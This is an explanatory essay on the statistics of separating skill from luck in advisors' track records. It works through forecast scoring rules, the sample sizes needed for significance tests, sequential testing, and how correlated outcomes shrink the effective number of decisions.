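# How Many Decisions It Takes to Tell a Skilled Advisor from a Lucky One

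## What skill and luck mean in an advisor's record

An advisor's track record is the list of recommendations or forecasts the advisor made and what happened after each one. Boards, investors and governments use these records to decide whom to trust next time. The advisor may be a person, a committee or a computer model. Every record reflects both skill and luck. Skill is the stable part of performance, which would show in the average over very many comparable decisions. Luck is the part that comes from chance events the advisor neither foresaw nor controlled. Statisticians can separate the two quite well when there are many outcomes, but strategic advice produces few, and over a short record a good advisor can look much like a lucky one.

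### Fermi and the generals

*Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, illustrates the problem with a version of a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi. Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, what makes a general "great". Groves answered that a great general was one who had won five battles in a row, and that about three in every hundred had done so. Fermi replied that if each battle is a coin flip, the chance of five straight wins is (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3 in 100. About as many generals would therefore meet Groves's definition even if none of them had any talent.

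The story is poorly sourced. Simkin and Roychowdhury cite only W. Edwards Deming's *Out of the Crisis*, a management book published in 1986, 32 years after Fermi died. The astronomer Carl Sagan printed another version in *The Demon-Haunted World*, which Andresen (2016) quotes on a blog. In that version, Fermi questions unnamed officers, who settle on "a few percent". An Italian paper, *Probabilità e Paradosso (Probability and Paradox)* (2007), introduces the story with "it is said" and calls the general Robert Groves. A contributor to an anonymous forum thread, *"Great generals" and mathematics*, reports that neither Laura Fermi's memoir nor Robert Norris's biography of Groves mentions the story, and that Sagan, who never met Fermi, said he had heard it at Chicago. If so, physicists passed the story on by word of mouth. It may be partly true, and Groves may have been added later.

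The arithmetic is correct whoever did it, but it doesn't establish the usual conclusion that five straight wins reflect probability rather than genius. Suppose that half of all generals win 60 percent of their battles and the other half win 40 percent. Then (0.6^5 + 0.4^5)/2, or 4.4 percent, will win five in a row, and nearly nine in ten of those will come from the better half. If every battle were an even bet, the figure would be 3.1 percent, and "a few percent" quoted from memory is too rough to distinguish the two. A contributor to the forum thread pointed out that the case for pure chance also requires knowing how many generals win four, six or seven in a row.

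### A result as benchmark, skill and noise

A simple equation covers both armies:

result = benchmark + skill + noise

An advisor's score on a single decision is the sum of a benchmark, an edge and noise. The benchmark is the performance the advisor is compared with, such as that of a coin flip, a base rate or a rival. The edge represents skill, and is how much better the advisor does on average than the benchmark. The noise is whatever remains. Suppose an advisor is right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and each call scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With a coin flip as the benchmark, a correct call is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4, and a wrong one is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.6. The noise in a single call has a standard deviation of 0.49, about five times the edge. Averaging over more calls shrinks the noise toward zero and leaves the edge unchanged.

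A coin flip can be too low a benchmark for skill. In a town where it rains one day in ten, anyone who predicts dry weather every morning is right 90 percent of the time, and would look like an expert compared with a coin flip's 50 percent.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) describe the relation between skill and luck more generally. They write success as s = f(q) + ε, where q is skill, f(q) is the average success of someone with that much skill, and ε is luck. F is the fraction of the variation in success that remains once skill is known, so it is 0 in a world of pure skill and 1 in a world of pure luck. For single battles in the mixed army above, F is 0.96. Skill explains only 4% of the variation in these outcomes, but that small share can still be valuable, since the better generals win three battles for every two that the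 worse ones win.

The line between skill and luck depends partly on what anyone could have known. In *The fair reward problem*, Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) call luck an epistemic concept because what counts as luck depends on the limits of someone's model. If an advisor regularly overlooks pending lawsuits that sink mergers, the oversight will lower the long-run average and counts as a lack of skill, even though a single case may look like bad luck. Better information does not eliminate the noise. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using unusually rich data on users, content and past performance, and their best model explained less than half of the variance.

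Good decisions can also end badly because of the noise term. Suppose an advisor recommends a plan that succeeds seven times in ten over one that succeeds five times in ten. The advice is sound, but the recommended plan still fails three times in ten. If the client could run both plans and their outcomes were independent, the worse plan would succeed while the better one failed in 15 percent of cases, and an observer who saw only that result would blame the advisor.

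Sornette and colleagues distinguish several ways of judging merit: by the raw outcome, by the outcome adjusted for the risk taken, or prospectively, by how well a system could adapt to possible futures. They consider raw outcomes good enough where skill dominates, as in chess, but paying for outcomes encourages gambling where luck dominates. A prospective judgement can work on a single decision, but its accuracy is limited by the judge's own understanding of what might have happened. Judging by a record of outcomes depends less on that understanding but is noisier.

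### False positives, power and edge

Groves's rule amounts to a statistical test that declares a general skilled if he wins five battles out of five. A false positive is an unskilled advisor declared skilled, and for a general who wins half his battles the chance of one is 1/32. Power is the probability that a test detects an edge of a given size when it exists. A general who wins 60 percent of his battles has an edge of ten percentage points over a coin flip, but he passes with probability 0.6^5, or 7.8 percent, so the rule misses more than nine in ten such generals. It also misses about two-thirds of generals who win four battles in five.

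| True success rate | Edge over a coin flip | Passes "five out of five" | Passes "at least eight out of ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 10 points | 7.8% | 17% |
| 80% | 30 points | 33% | 68% |

The top row gives the false positive rates and the other rows give the power. A test with ten battles works better than one with five, but it still misses a ten-point edge five times in six.

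The share of skilled advisors among those who pass a test depends partly on how many there were to begin with. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 advisors are right 60 percent of the time and the rest guess. If passing means getting five out of five, the false positive rate is 3 percent, so about 30 guessers will pass, along with 4 of the skilled advisors. Far fewer than 97 percent of those who pass are therefore skilled. Bayesian methods take the initial number of skilled advisors into account.

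### Scoring stated probabilities

So far each call has counted as right or wrong. A scoring rule can also use the probability an advisor states, such as "80 percent likely." The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

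| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score this follows from an identity that MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses to separate luck from skill. Let p be the true probability of an event, q the stated one and X the outcome. Then

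(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

This equation again separates benchmark, skill and noise. The term p(1 − p) is the expected score of someone who knows the true probability, (q − p)² is the penalty for a forecast that differs from it, and the last term averages zero. Since the penalty is zero only at q = p, forecasting a probability other than the one you believe can only worsen your score on average.

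MacKay takes a forecaster who is ten points off on questions whose true probability is one half. The penalty for this error is 0.01 per question, which is small compared with the luck term's standard deviation of 0.1. This forecaster still beats a perfect one about 16 percent of the time over 100 questions, and about 2 percent of the time over 400. Real comparisons are even harder because nobody knows the true probabilities.

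Even so, probabilities contain information that right-or-wrong verdicts leave out. Suppose two advisors forecast the same ten events, one saying 90 percent each time and the other 60 percent. If nine of the events happen, both advisors are right nine times, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.18. If only six happen, their verdicts tie again, but the scores are 0.33 and 0.24, and the confident advisor has done worse than someone who said 50 percent throughout. Because both advisors always predict that the event will happen, their verdicts would tie however many events they forecast this way.

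The two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. Someone who says "impossible" about an event that then happens loses one point on the Brier score but takes an infinite penalty on the log score, which no later forecasts can make up for. MacKay defends that severity by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. If a gambler stakes optimally against a bookmaker, the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's money grows equals the gambler's lead over the bookmaker in log score. The Brier score is easier to split into components, as the identity shows. Neither score allows a fair comparison across different sets of questions. A lazy forecaster who gives the town's average chance of rain every day gets a Brier score of 0.09 in the town where it rains one day in ten, and 0.25 in a town where it rains on half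 the days.

### Four questions about a record

People use track records to answer several questions, often without noticing that they have switched between them. The simplest is whether an advisor is better than chance. Answering it means comparing one record with a fixed standard, so the only noise is in that advisor's record.

Telling whether A is better than B usually takes more decisions than telling whether either is better than chance. The gap between two competent advisors is likely to be narrower than the gap between either one and a coin, and if they advised on different decisions, each record adds its own noise. Comparing them on the same questions helps a great deal, because much of the luck then affects both in the same way. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 shared questions must differ by about 0.02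 before equal ability starts to look implausible.

*Who is the best of many?* is harder still to answer, because whoever comes top has probably had good luck as well as skill. MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He scored 0.298 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score, where lower is better, and forecasts based on historical frequencies would have scored 0.327. He beat the runner-up by only 0.002, less than a tenth of his lead over that benchmark, and concluded that he had probably got lucky. A record can be respectable evidence that someone beats a simple benchmark but almost no evidence that he is the best of the group. Deutsch and Madow (1961), in *A note on the appearance of wisdom in large bureaucratic organizations*, asked whether a large enough organisation will contain an official who looks wise by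 chance alone.

We can establish whether advisors in a group differ in skill without being able to tell which ones are better. Suppose 200 advisors each make 20 yes-or-no calls. If they all guess, their percentages correct will scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 11 points. If half have a 60 percent chance of being right on each call and half have a 40 percent chance, the standard deviation is 15 points, and 200 records are enough to detect the difference clearly. But a typical record for one of the better advisors is 12 right out of 20, and a guesser does at least that well one time in four.

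Simkin and Roychowdhury examined skill and luck in the records of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. The pilots lost 10.7 percent of their engagements, counting only those that ended in a credited victory or in the pilot's death or capture. If every pilot had faced that same risk in each engagement, the chance that at least one would reach 80 victories, the score of Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", would have been 29 percent. His total alone is therefore weak evidence of exceptional skill. But the records as a whole do not fit the assumption of equal risk. The rate of defeat fell from about 25 percent in the first recorded engagement to 7 percent in the fifth, and levelled off near 3 percent after about ten. Either the weaker pilots dropped out or the survivors learned, and the data cannot separate the two. Assuming no learning, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that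 Richthofen was most likely in the top 27 percent for skill.

All of these calculations assume that someone can grade each outcome and attribute it to the advice. Grading and attribution were difficult even in air combat. The British counted "moral" victories, such as driving an enemy aircraft down out of control, and when three pilots shot down one aircraft together, each was credited with a full victory. With strategic decisions, people often dispute whether the result was a success, because the aims were vague or changed. They dispute just as often whether the advice produced the result, because the client followed only part of it and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

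## How many independent outcomes are needed

The number of outcomes needed depends mainly on the size of the advisor's edge relative to the noise in a single outcome. To isolate that relation, we assume that everyone agrees on how to grade each outcome, that the advice caused it, and that outcomes are independent, so one result doesn't help predict the next. These assumptions are generous, and correlation between outcomes usually makes the true numbers larger than the ones below.

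### Right-or-wrong advice

Take an advisor who is right with probability p, and a benchmark of 50 percent. Over N decisions, a guesser's share of correct calls averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. The advisor's share averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p))/√N. A test needs a pass mark somewhere between the two averages. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 80 percent lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. A pass mark that lets through 5 percent of guessers and 80 percent of skilled advisors must therefore satisfy

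0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√N = p − 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))/√N

Solving for N gives

N = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

*Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the general version of this formula. In its example, a factory manager uses the formula to check whether the share of defective products has risen. For an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time, the numerator is 1.235. Dividing this by the edge of 0.1 and squaring the result gives 152.5, so the test needs 153 decisions.

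| True success rate | Decisions needed (5% false positives, 80% power) | Same, with correction for whole numbers | Decisions needed (1% false positives, 90% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 637 | 1,298 |
| 60% | 153 | 163 | 321 |
| 70% | 37 | 42 | 77 |
| 80% | 15 | 19 | 32 |

The correction adds 1 divided by the edge, because correct calls come in whole numbers and the normal curve is smooth. It matters most when N is small. An exact calculation for the 80 percent advisor shows that 15 decisions give only 65 percent power and that the test needs 18. For the 70 percent advisor, the uncorrected figure is about right. If the pass mark is 24 correct out of 37, 4.9 percent of guessers and 81 percent of 70 percent advisors will pass.

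An advisor who makes ten gradable recommendations a year would need about 15 years to demonstrate a 60 percent success rate, and more than 60 years for 55 percent.

Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. If the edge is half as large, the noise must also be half as large for the edge to stand out equally well. That takes four times as many decisions, because the standard deviation of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of N. For small edges over a coin flip, the number needed is about 1.55 divided by the square of the edge. An advisor who is right 52 percent of the time has an edge of 0.02 and would need nearly 3,900 decisions.

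The same edge can take fewer decisions to detect against a different benchmark. In the town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time has a five-point edge over someone who always predicts dry weather. Detecting it takes about 184 days instead of 617, because outcomes vary less when nearly every call is right. A client needs more decisions to compare two advisors who worked on different ones. Telling a 60 percent advisor from a 50 percent one when both rates are unknown takes about 305 decisions from each.

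### A record of ten decisions

The normal approximation becomes unreliable for short records. NIST suggests using it only when the benchmark implies at least five expected successes and five expected failures, a condition that ten decisions judged against a coin flip just meet. Even then, the test must require nine correct calls, while the approximation gives a pass mark of 7.6, which rounds up to eight. A guesser gets eight or more right in 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or 5.5 percent, which is over the 5 percent limit, and nine or more right in 11 sequences, or 1.1 percent.

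An advisor who is right 70 percent of the time gets all ten right with probability 0.7^10 = 0.028 and exactly nine right with probability 10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 = 0.121, so the chance of passing, which is the test's power, is 15 percent. The chance is less than 5 percent for an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time, 38 percent for one who is right 80 percent of the time, and about 74 percent for one who is right 90 percent of the time.

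Part of this weakness comes from the strict 5 percent limit. If the client accepts eight out of ten, the false positive rate rises from 1.1 to 5.5 percent, but the 70 percent advisor's chance of passing rises from 15 to 38 percent. That may be sensible when the client loses more by dismissing a good advisor than by keeping a poor one. Even so, more than six in ten of these advisors would still fail the test.

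### Returns and other graded outcomes

Investment returns and similar outcomes differ in size, so a record of them contains more than a count of successes. Let μ be the average edge per period and σ the standard deviation of the noise in one period. The average over N periods has a standard error of σ/√N, so the expected edge measured in standard errors is

t = (μ/σ) × √N

and the number of periods needed for 5 percent false positives and 80 percent power is

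N = [(1.645 + 0.842) × σ/μ]² ≈ 6.2 × (σ/μ)²

Suppose an investment advisor beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and this margin has a standard deviation of 4 points from year to year. The expected t-statistic reaches 2, a common threshold for statistical significance, after 16 years. The advisor still has only an even chance of reaching the threshold by then, because the actual result is as likely to fall below the expected value as above it. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes 33 years with this threshold, or 25 with the one-sided 5 percent test.

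Financial writers often quote the earlier date, when t is expected to reach 2. *Paradox of Skill*, published by the investment adviser IFA, gives 36 years for a fund with the same 2-point edge and 6 points of noise, which it describes as representative of actively managed US equity funds. Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* reports an example that the finance professor Kenneth French gave on a podcast, in which an edge of 5 points with 20 points of noise takes 64 years. Both calculations are correct, but half of the managers with those edges would still have a t below 2 after that many years. IFA also describes the result as being 95 percent sure that the manager has some skill. That confuses the test's error rate with the chance that the manager is unskilled, which also depends on how common skill is.

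*Why No One Can Tell Who's Winning* describes a simulation of 100 portfolio managers investing for ten years. Ten were programmed to outperform, ten to underperform and the other 80 to perform at random. As a group, the outperformers earned more than twice the return of the underperformers. Yet only three managers had risk-adjusted returns significantly above the market, and two of them were random performers. The test therefore detected at most one of the ten skilled managers.

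### Forecasts stated as probabilities

For probability forecasts, the edge is the difference between two scores. The identity that MacKay uses to split the Brier score also explains his figures for a forecaster who is ten points off. With p, q and X again standing for the true probability, the stated one and the outcome, the gap between this forecaster and a perfect one on a single question is

(X − q)² − (X − p)² = (q − p)² − 2(q − p)(X − p)

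Suppose every event has a true probability of 50 percent and a forecaster always says 60 percent. The forecaster's score is better than a perfect forecaster's by 0.09 when the event happens and worse by 0.11 when it doesn't. The perfect forecaster's average advantage is 0.01 per event, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to 0.01, the same size as the expected gap. The worse forecaster then wins only if luck shifts the average by more than one standard deviation in their favor, and the chance of that is 16 percent. Over 400 questions, the shift must exceed two standard deviations, so the chance falls to 2 percent. Counting events gives the same answer for 100 questions. The worse forecaster wins if more than 55 events happen and ties if exactly 55 do. The chance of an outright win is 13.6 percent, and adding half the chance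 of a tie brings it to 16 percent.

The average gap of 0.01 is one-tenth of its standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio is almost the same for the 55 percent advisor, whose edge is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so both cases require almost the same number of outcomes. A test with a 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent power needs about 620 questions to detect that the forecaster is ten points off. The ratio is higher when events are less evenly balanced. If the true probability is 90 percent and the forecaster says 80, the average gap is still 0.01, but its standard deviation falls to 0.06, so the perfect forecaster is one standard deviation ahead after 36 questions instead of 100.

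For real comparisons, where the true probabilities are unknown, MacKay derives an upper limit on the noise. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, luck gives the difference in their average scores over N questions a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. His threshold of 0.02 for 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1 is twice this limit. Even a perfect forecaster passes it only about 16 percent of the time against a rival who is ten points off, because the average lead is just 0.01.

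Some real comparisons show larger gaps. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared two websites that combine their users' forecasts, on 64 questions that both had covered. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, a gap more than twice the one in MacKay's example. Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions, and the difference in average scores was statistically significant in a paired test, which uses the gap between the two scores on each question. The low scores suggest that most questions were not close to even, which reduces the noise. The author worked for Metaculus and disclosed it.

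### A simulated contest

Nikos Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, studied the same problem by simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. In a simulation the true probabilities are known, so one forecaster can be made perfect.

Bosse ran 1,000 replications. In each one, he drew true probabilities for 1,000 questions evenly between 0 and 1, then drew an outcome for each question. He created five forecasters by adding random noise to the log odds of the true probabilities, ln(p/(1 − p)), with standard deviations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. He used log odds because a five-point change in probability changes the odds much more near certainty than near 50 percent. Moving from 50 to 55 percent changes the odds from 1:1 to 11:9, while moving from 94.5 to 99.5 percent changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. He scored the forecasts with the log score and used a paired t-test to compare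 each noisy forecaster with the one without noise, for different numbers of questions.

The perfect forecaster's log score averaged 0.501 and the noisiest forecaster's averaged 0.581. The forecaster with noise of 0.5 was off by 6.5 percentage points on average. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster still beat the perfect one about 8 percent of the time, and the one with half as much noise beat it about 24 percent of the time. Even with 100 questions, which Bosse considers a lot for a forecasting tournament, a fairly large difference in performance was statistically significant less than half the time.

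These results agree with a short calculation. If the noise has standard deviation s, the average penalty per question is about s²/12, and luck makes the gap in scores on each question vary with a standard deviation of about s/√6. The ratio of penalty to luck is again about one to ten with s = 0.5, and about one to five with s = 1. After 50 questions the perfect forecaster is therefore ahead by 0.7 or 1.4 standard errors, which leaves the noisy forecasters a 24 or 8 percent chance of scoring better. By the same approximation, a two-sided 5 percent test would need about 750 questions to reach 80 percent power with s = 0.5, and about 190 with s = 1. A commenter on the essay did a similar check with events that happen 45 percent of the time and a forecaster who always says 55. That forecaster looks better than one who always says 45 in 24 percent of contests with 51 questions, and in 8 percent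 of contests with 201.

Another commenter asked whether a difference in skill matters if 100 questions can't reveal it. It can, because its value depends on the stakes and has no fixed relation to how easily a test can detect it. Over 150 decisions, an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time makes about 15 more correct calls than a guesser. If each is worth a million dollars, the client gains about 15 million, even if nobody can prove that the advisor had skill. The difference may matter little when the choice is between two forecasters who are both good and nearly equal, because the client loses little by choosing the worse one.

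### How much evidence one decision carries

There is a limit to what any statistical test, however good, can extract from right-or-wrong outcomes. The likelihood ratio shows where that limit lies. It is the probability of the record if the advisor has a stated level of skill, divided by its probability if the advisor is guessing. For a 60 percent advisor, each correct call multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each wrong call multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

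Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums. If the advisor really is right 60 percent of the time, the average gain per decision is

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

in units called nats, where one nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses, a standard measure of how easily data can tell them apart. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires ln(20), or about 3.0 nats, so it takes about 150 decisions on average. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which uses this method to monitor errors in a retrieval system, calls the same quotient the "natural evidence scale".

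Betting offers another way to understand the limit. MacKay describes a gambler who gets even odds on a coin and knows that it lands heads with probability p. The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if each stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of it. At 60 percent that is a fifth, so each win multiplies the money by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8, just as each outcome changes the likelihood ratio. Finding 20-to-1 evidence that the advisor beats a coin is therefore equivalent to turning one dollar into 20 by betting on the advisor's calls. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) proves that no other betting strategy that is fair under the guessing hypothesis has higher expected logarithmic growth. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the likelihood ratio also minimises the expected time to reach a threshold as the threshold becomes very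 demanding.

A 60 percent advisor's record reaches 20-to-1 evidence of skill after 150 decisions only on average. The log evidence at that point has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.4, and about one such advisor in nine will have a record that fits guessing better than skill. The probability that an advisor is skilled also depends on how common skill is. In the earlier pool, where 50 of 1,000 advisors had skill, the odds before seeing the record are 1 to 19, so 20-to-1 evidence makes an advisor about 50 percent likely to be skilled, not 95 percent.

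Testing for the wrong level of skill can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If the client tests for a 70 percent advisor, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6, and nine correct calls out of ten produce evidence of about 12 to 1 for skill. But if the advisor's true rate is 60 percent, the log evidence falls by 0.002 per decision on average, and a long record will slowly come to favour guessing. MacKay describes a gambling version of this problem, in which money grows much more slowly for someone who overestimates the edge and bets too much.

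Recording more about each decision raises the limit. Suppose an advisor is right half the time on half of the questions and 70 percent of the time on the rest, and knows which are which. Judged by verdicts alone, the advisor is right 60 percent of the time, which yields 0.020 nats per decision. If the advisor also states these probabilities, the average doubles to 0.041 nats, and reaching 20-to-1 evidence takes about 73 decisions. The increase comes from the client being able to see which calls to ignore.

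### Stopping when the evidence is clear

The sample sizes in the first table apply when the client chooses N in advance and waits for every outcome. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented a method that lets the client stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The client updates the likelihood ratio after each outcome. If it rises to (1 − β)/α, the client declares the advisor skilled, and if it falls to β/(1 − α), the client concludes that the advisor is guessing. α is the false positive rate, and β is the chance of missing a skilled advisor. With a 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent power, the two limits are 0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

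For a 70 percent advisor, the ratio starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.4 after each correct call and by 0.6 after each wrong one. Nine correct calls in a row are enough to reach the upper limit. Four wrong calls in a row reach the lower one. With mixed results the test continues. To find the average length, divide the average log evidence at the end by the average gain per decision. If the advisor is skilled, the test ends at the upper limit 80 percent of the time and at the lower limit 20 percent of the time, so

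average N = [0.8 × ln(16) + 0.2 × ln(0.21)] / 0.082 ≈ 23

where 0.082 is the number of nats per decision for a 70 percent advisor. The fixed test needs 37.

| True success rate | Fixed test | Average to reach 20-to-1 evidence | Sequential test, advisor is skilled | Sequential test, advisor is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 598 | 381 | 267 |
| 60% | 153 | 149 | 95 | 66 |
| 70% | 37 | 36 | 23 | 15 |
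| 80% | 15 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The sequential figures are slightly too low because the last outcome usually pushes the ratio past the limit, not exactly to it. This matters most in the bottom row, where each call moves the ratio a long way. The close match between the fixed test and 20-to-1 evidence is partly a coincidence and would disappear with different error rates.

In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. A client who wants to identify a 70 percent advisor in fewer than 23 decisions on average must therefore accept more errors or collect more information about each decision.

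The number of decisions needed also varies widely around the average. Armitage, in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, warns that individual tests can run very long, and describes versions with a maximum length that are only slightly less efficient. Tests tend to run longest when the advisor's true accuracy lies between the two hypothesized rates. A test that compares 50 with 70 percent is slowest for an advisor who is right about 60 percent of the time. Even then, the average is only about 25 decisions, well below 37.

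### Repeated looks at the record

If a board applies an ordinary 5 percent test at every annual review and acts on the first significant result, its false positive rate will be far higher than 5 percent, because each review is another chance for an unskilled advisor's record to look significant by luck. Boards that review advisors this way may think they are using a sequential test, but a proper sequential test corrects for the repeated reviews.

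*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives false-positive rates for repeated comparisons of two equally effective treatments. Testing at the two-sided 5 percent level at each of two equally spaced looks at the data produces a significant result 8 percent of the time. The rate rises to 14 percent with five looks, 19 percent with ten and 37 percent with 100. With unlimited looks, a significant result is certain eventually.

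Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Of these, 33 had examined results while the trial was in progress, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. His remedy is to decide the number of looks in advance and set a stricter p-value threshold for each. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 5 percent requires a threshold of about 0.01 at each of ten looks, or 0.0158 at each of five. In a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations, the p-value at the fifth look was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so Pocock called the apparent advantage "interesting but inconclusive".

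The likelihood ratio does not need this adjustment. If an advisor is guessing, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the client checks. This follows from the betting interpretation, since a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 dollars. If the client tests for 70 percent accuracy and the advisor's true accuracy is 60 percent, skill is harder to detect, but the false positive rate does not rise.

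*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) extends this protection to comparisons between two forecasters. Its method produces a range for the average difference in their scores that remains valid at every point, so an observer can check after each question and stop whenever they like. To allow this, the range has to be wider than an ordinary confidence interval calculated at a single, preplanned look. The paper applies the method to forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight and by Las Vegas bookmakers for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019.

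Strategic advisors rarely produce outcomes at anything like that rate. Armitage points out that sequential methods only work if results arrive without too much delay, and gives the counterexample of a social policy whose effects take five years to assess. If an advisor makes all 37 recommendations before the client learns how the first turned out, stopping after 23 outcomes shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of decisions the client based on untested advice.

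## What correlated and delayed outcomes do to the count

The sample sizes above assume that luck affects each outcome independently. But one recession can make ten recommendations fail at once, and those ten failures may be little better evidence than one. The outcomes of strategic advice also arrive late, so much of the record may still be missing when a client has to decide whether to keep the advisor.

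### Effective sample size

Suppose an advisor has n outcomes, the noise in each has variance σ², and the noise in any two has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the outcomes were independent, this would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones, which means it has to produce the same variance:

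effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty outcomes with a correlation r of 0.2 give as much information as 20/4.8, or about 4.2, independent ones. As the number of outcomes grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 5 in this case. It can't go higher because a share r of the noise variance is common to all the outcomes, and averaging reduces only the rest.

| Outcomes observed | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.2 |
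|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 66.9 | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Even a slight correlation between outcomes matters when the advisor's edge is small. Detecting an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time takes 153 independent outcomes. At r = 0.005 it takes 648, and at r = 0.01 no record is long enough, because any number of outcomes with that correlation provides no more information than 100 independent ones.

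Correlation also makes unskilled advisors pass tests of skill more often. Suppose all of an advisor's recommendations assume that interest rates will fall, and the advisor has an even chance of being right. Each recommendation has a 72 percent chance of succeeding if rates fall and a 28 percent chance if they don't. The advisor is right half the time in the long run, and any two outcomes have a correlation of about 0.2. If a test requires 15 correct calls out of 20, 2 percent of guessers pass when outcomes are independent. This advisor passes about 25 percent of the time, almost always because rates fell.

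### Where the correlation comes from

The interest-rate example combines two common causes of correlated outcomes. A single shock can decide many calls at once, including calls that the advisor made for different reasons. Many recommendations can also rest on a single worldview. An advisor who believes that rival states usually back down may give the same advice on a tariff and on a naval patrol, and a client who treats these as separate subjects may not notice that both test the same belief.

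Consequences that overlap in time are a third cause. Suppose an advisor makes one recommendation a year and the client judges each by its results over the following five years. Consecutive recommendations share four of their five years. If the yearly results are independent and equally variable, the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours, 0.6 between recommendations two years apart, and zero from five years on. Twenty such recommendations take 24 years to play out and are worth about 4.3 independent ones. The effective count grows without limit as recommendations are added, and 40 are worth about 8.3, but each additional independent outcome takes about five years. Successive private equity funds from one manager often overlap in this way.

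Spreading decisions across separate shocks helps more than adding decisions under the same one. If the 20 calls fall into five unrelated groups of four, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, each group counts as 4/1.6 = 2.5 independent outcomes, and the whole record counts as 12.5 independent outcomes instead of 4.2. With groups of that size, the 60 percent advisor would need about 245 decisions from about 61 separate groups.

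### Comparing two advisors on the same events

Correlation can also work in the client's favour, because luck that two advisors share on the same events cancels in the difference between their scores. If the scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference on one event is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

With different events for each advisor, the last term is zero.

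If forecaster A always says 60 percent and forecaster B always says 70 percent for events that each have a true probability of 50 percent, their expected Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.29. When they forecast different events, a client needs about 340 forecasts from each to detect the 0.03 gap with the usual 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent power. When they forecast the same events, about 70 from each are enough, because both scores improve if an event happens and worsen if it doesn't.

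If each piece of advice is simply right or wrong, decisions that both advisors get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores. Telling an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is right 50 percent took about 305 decisions each when they advised on different decisions. If they advise on the same decisions, and exactly one of them is right on a quarter of those, about 150 are enough.

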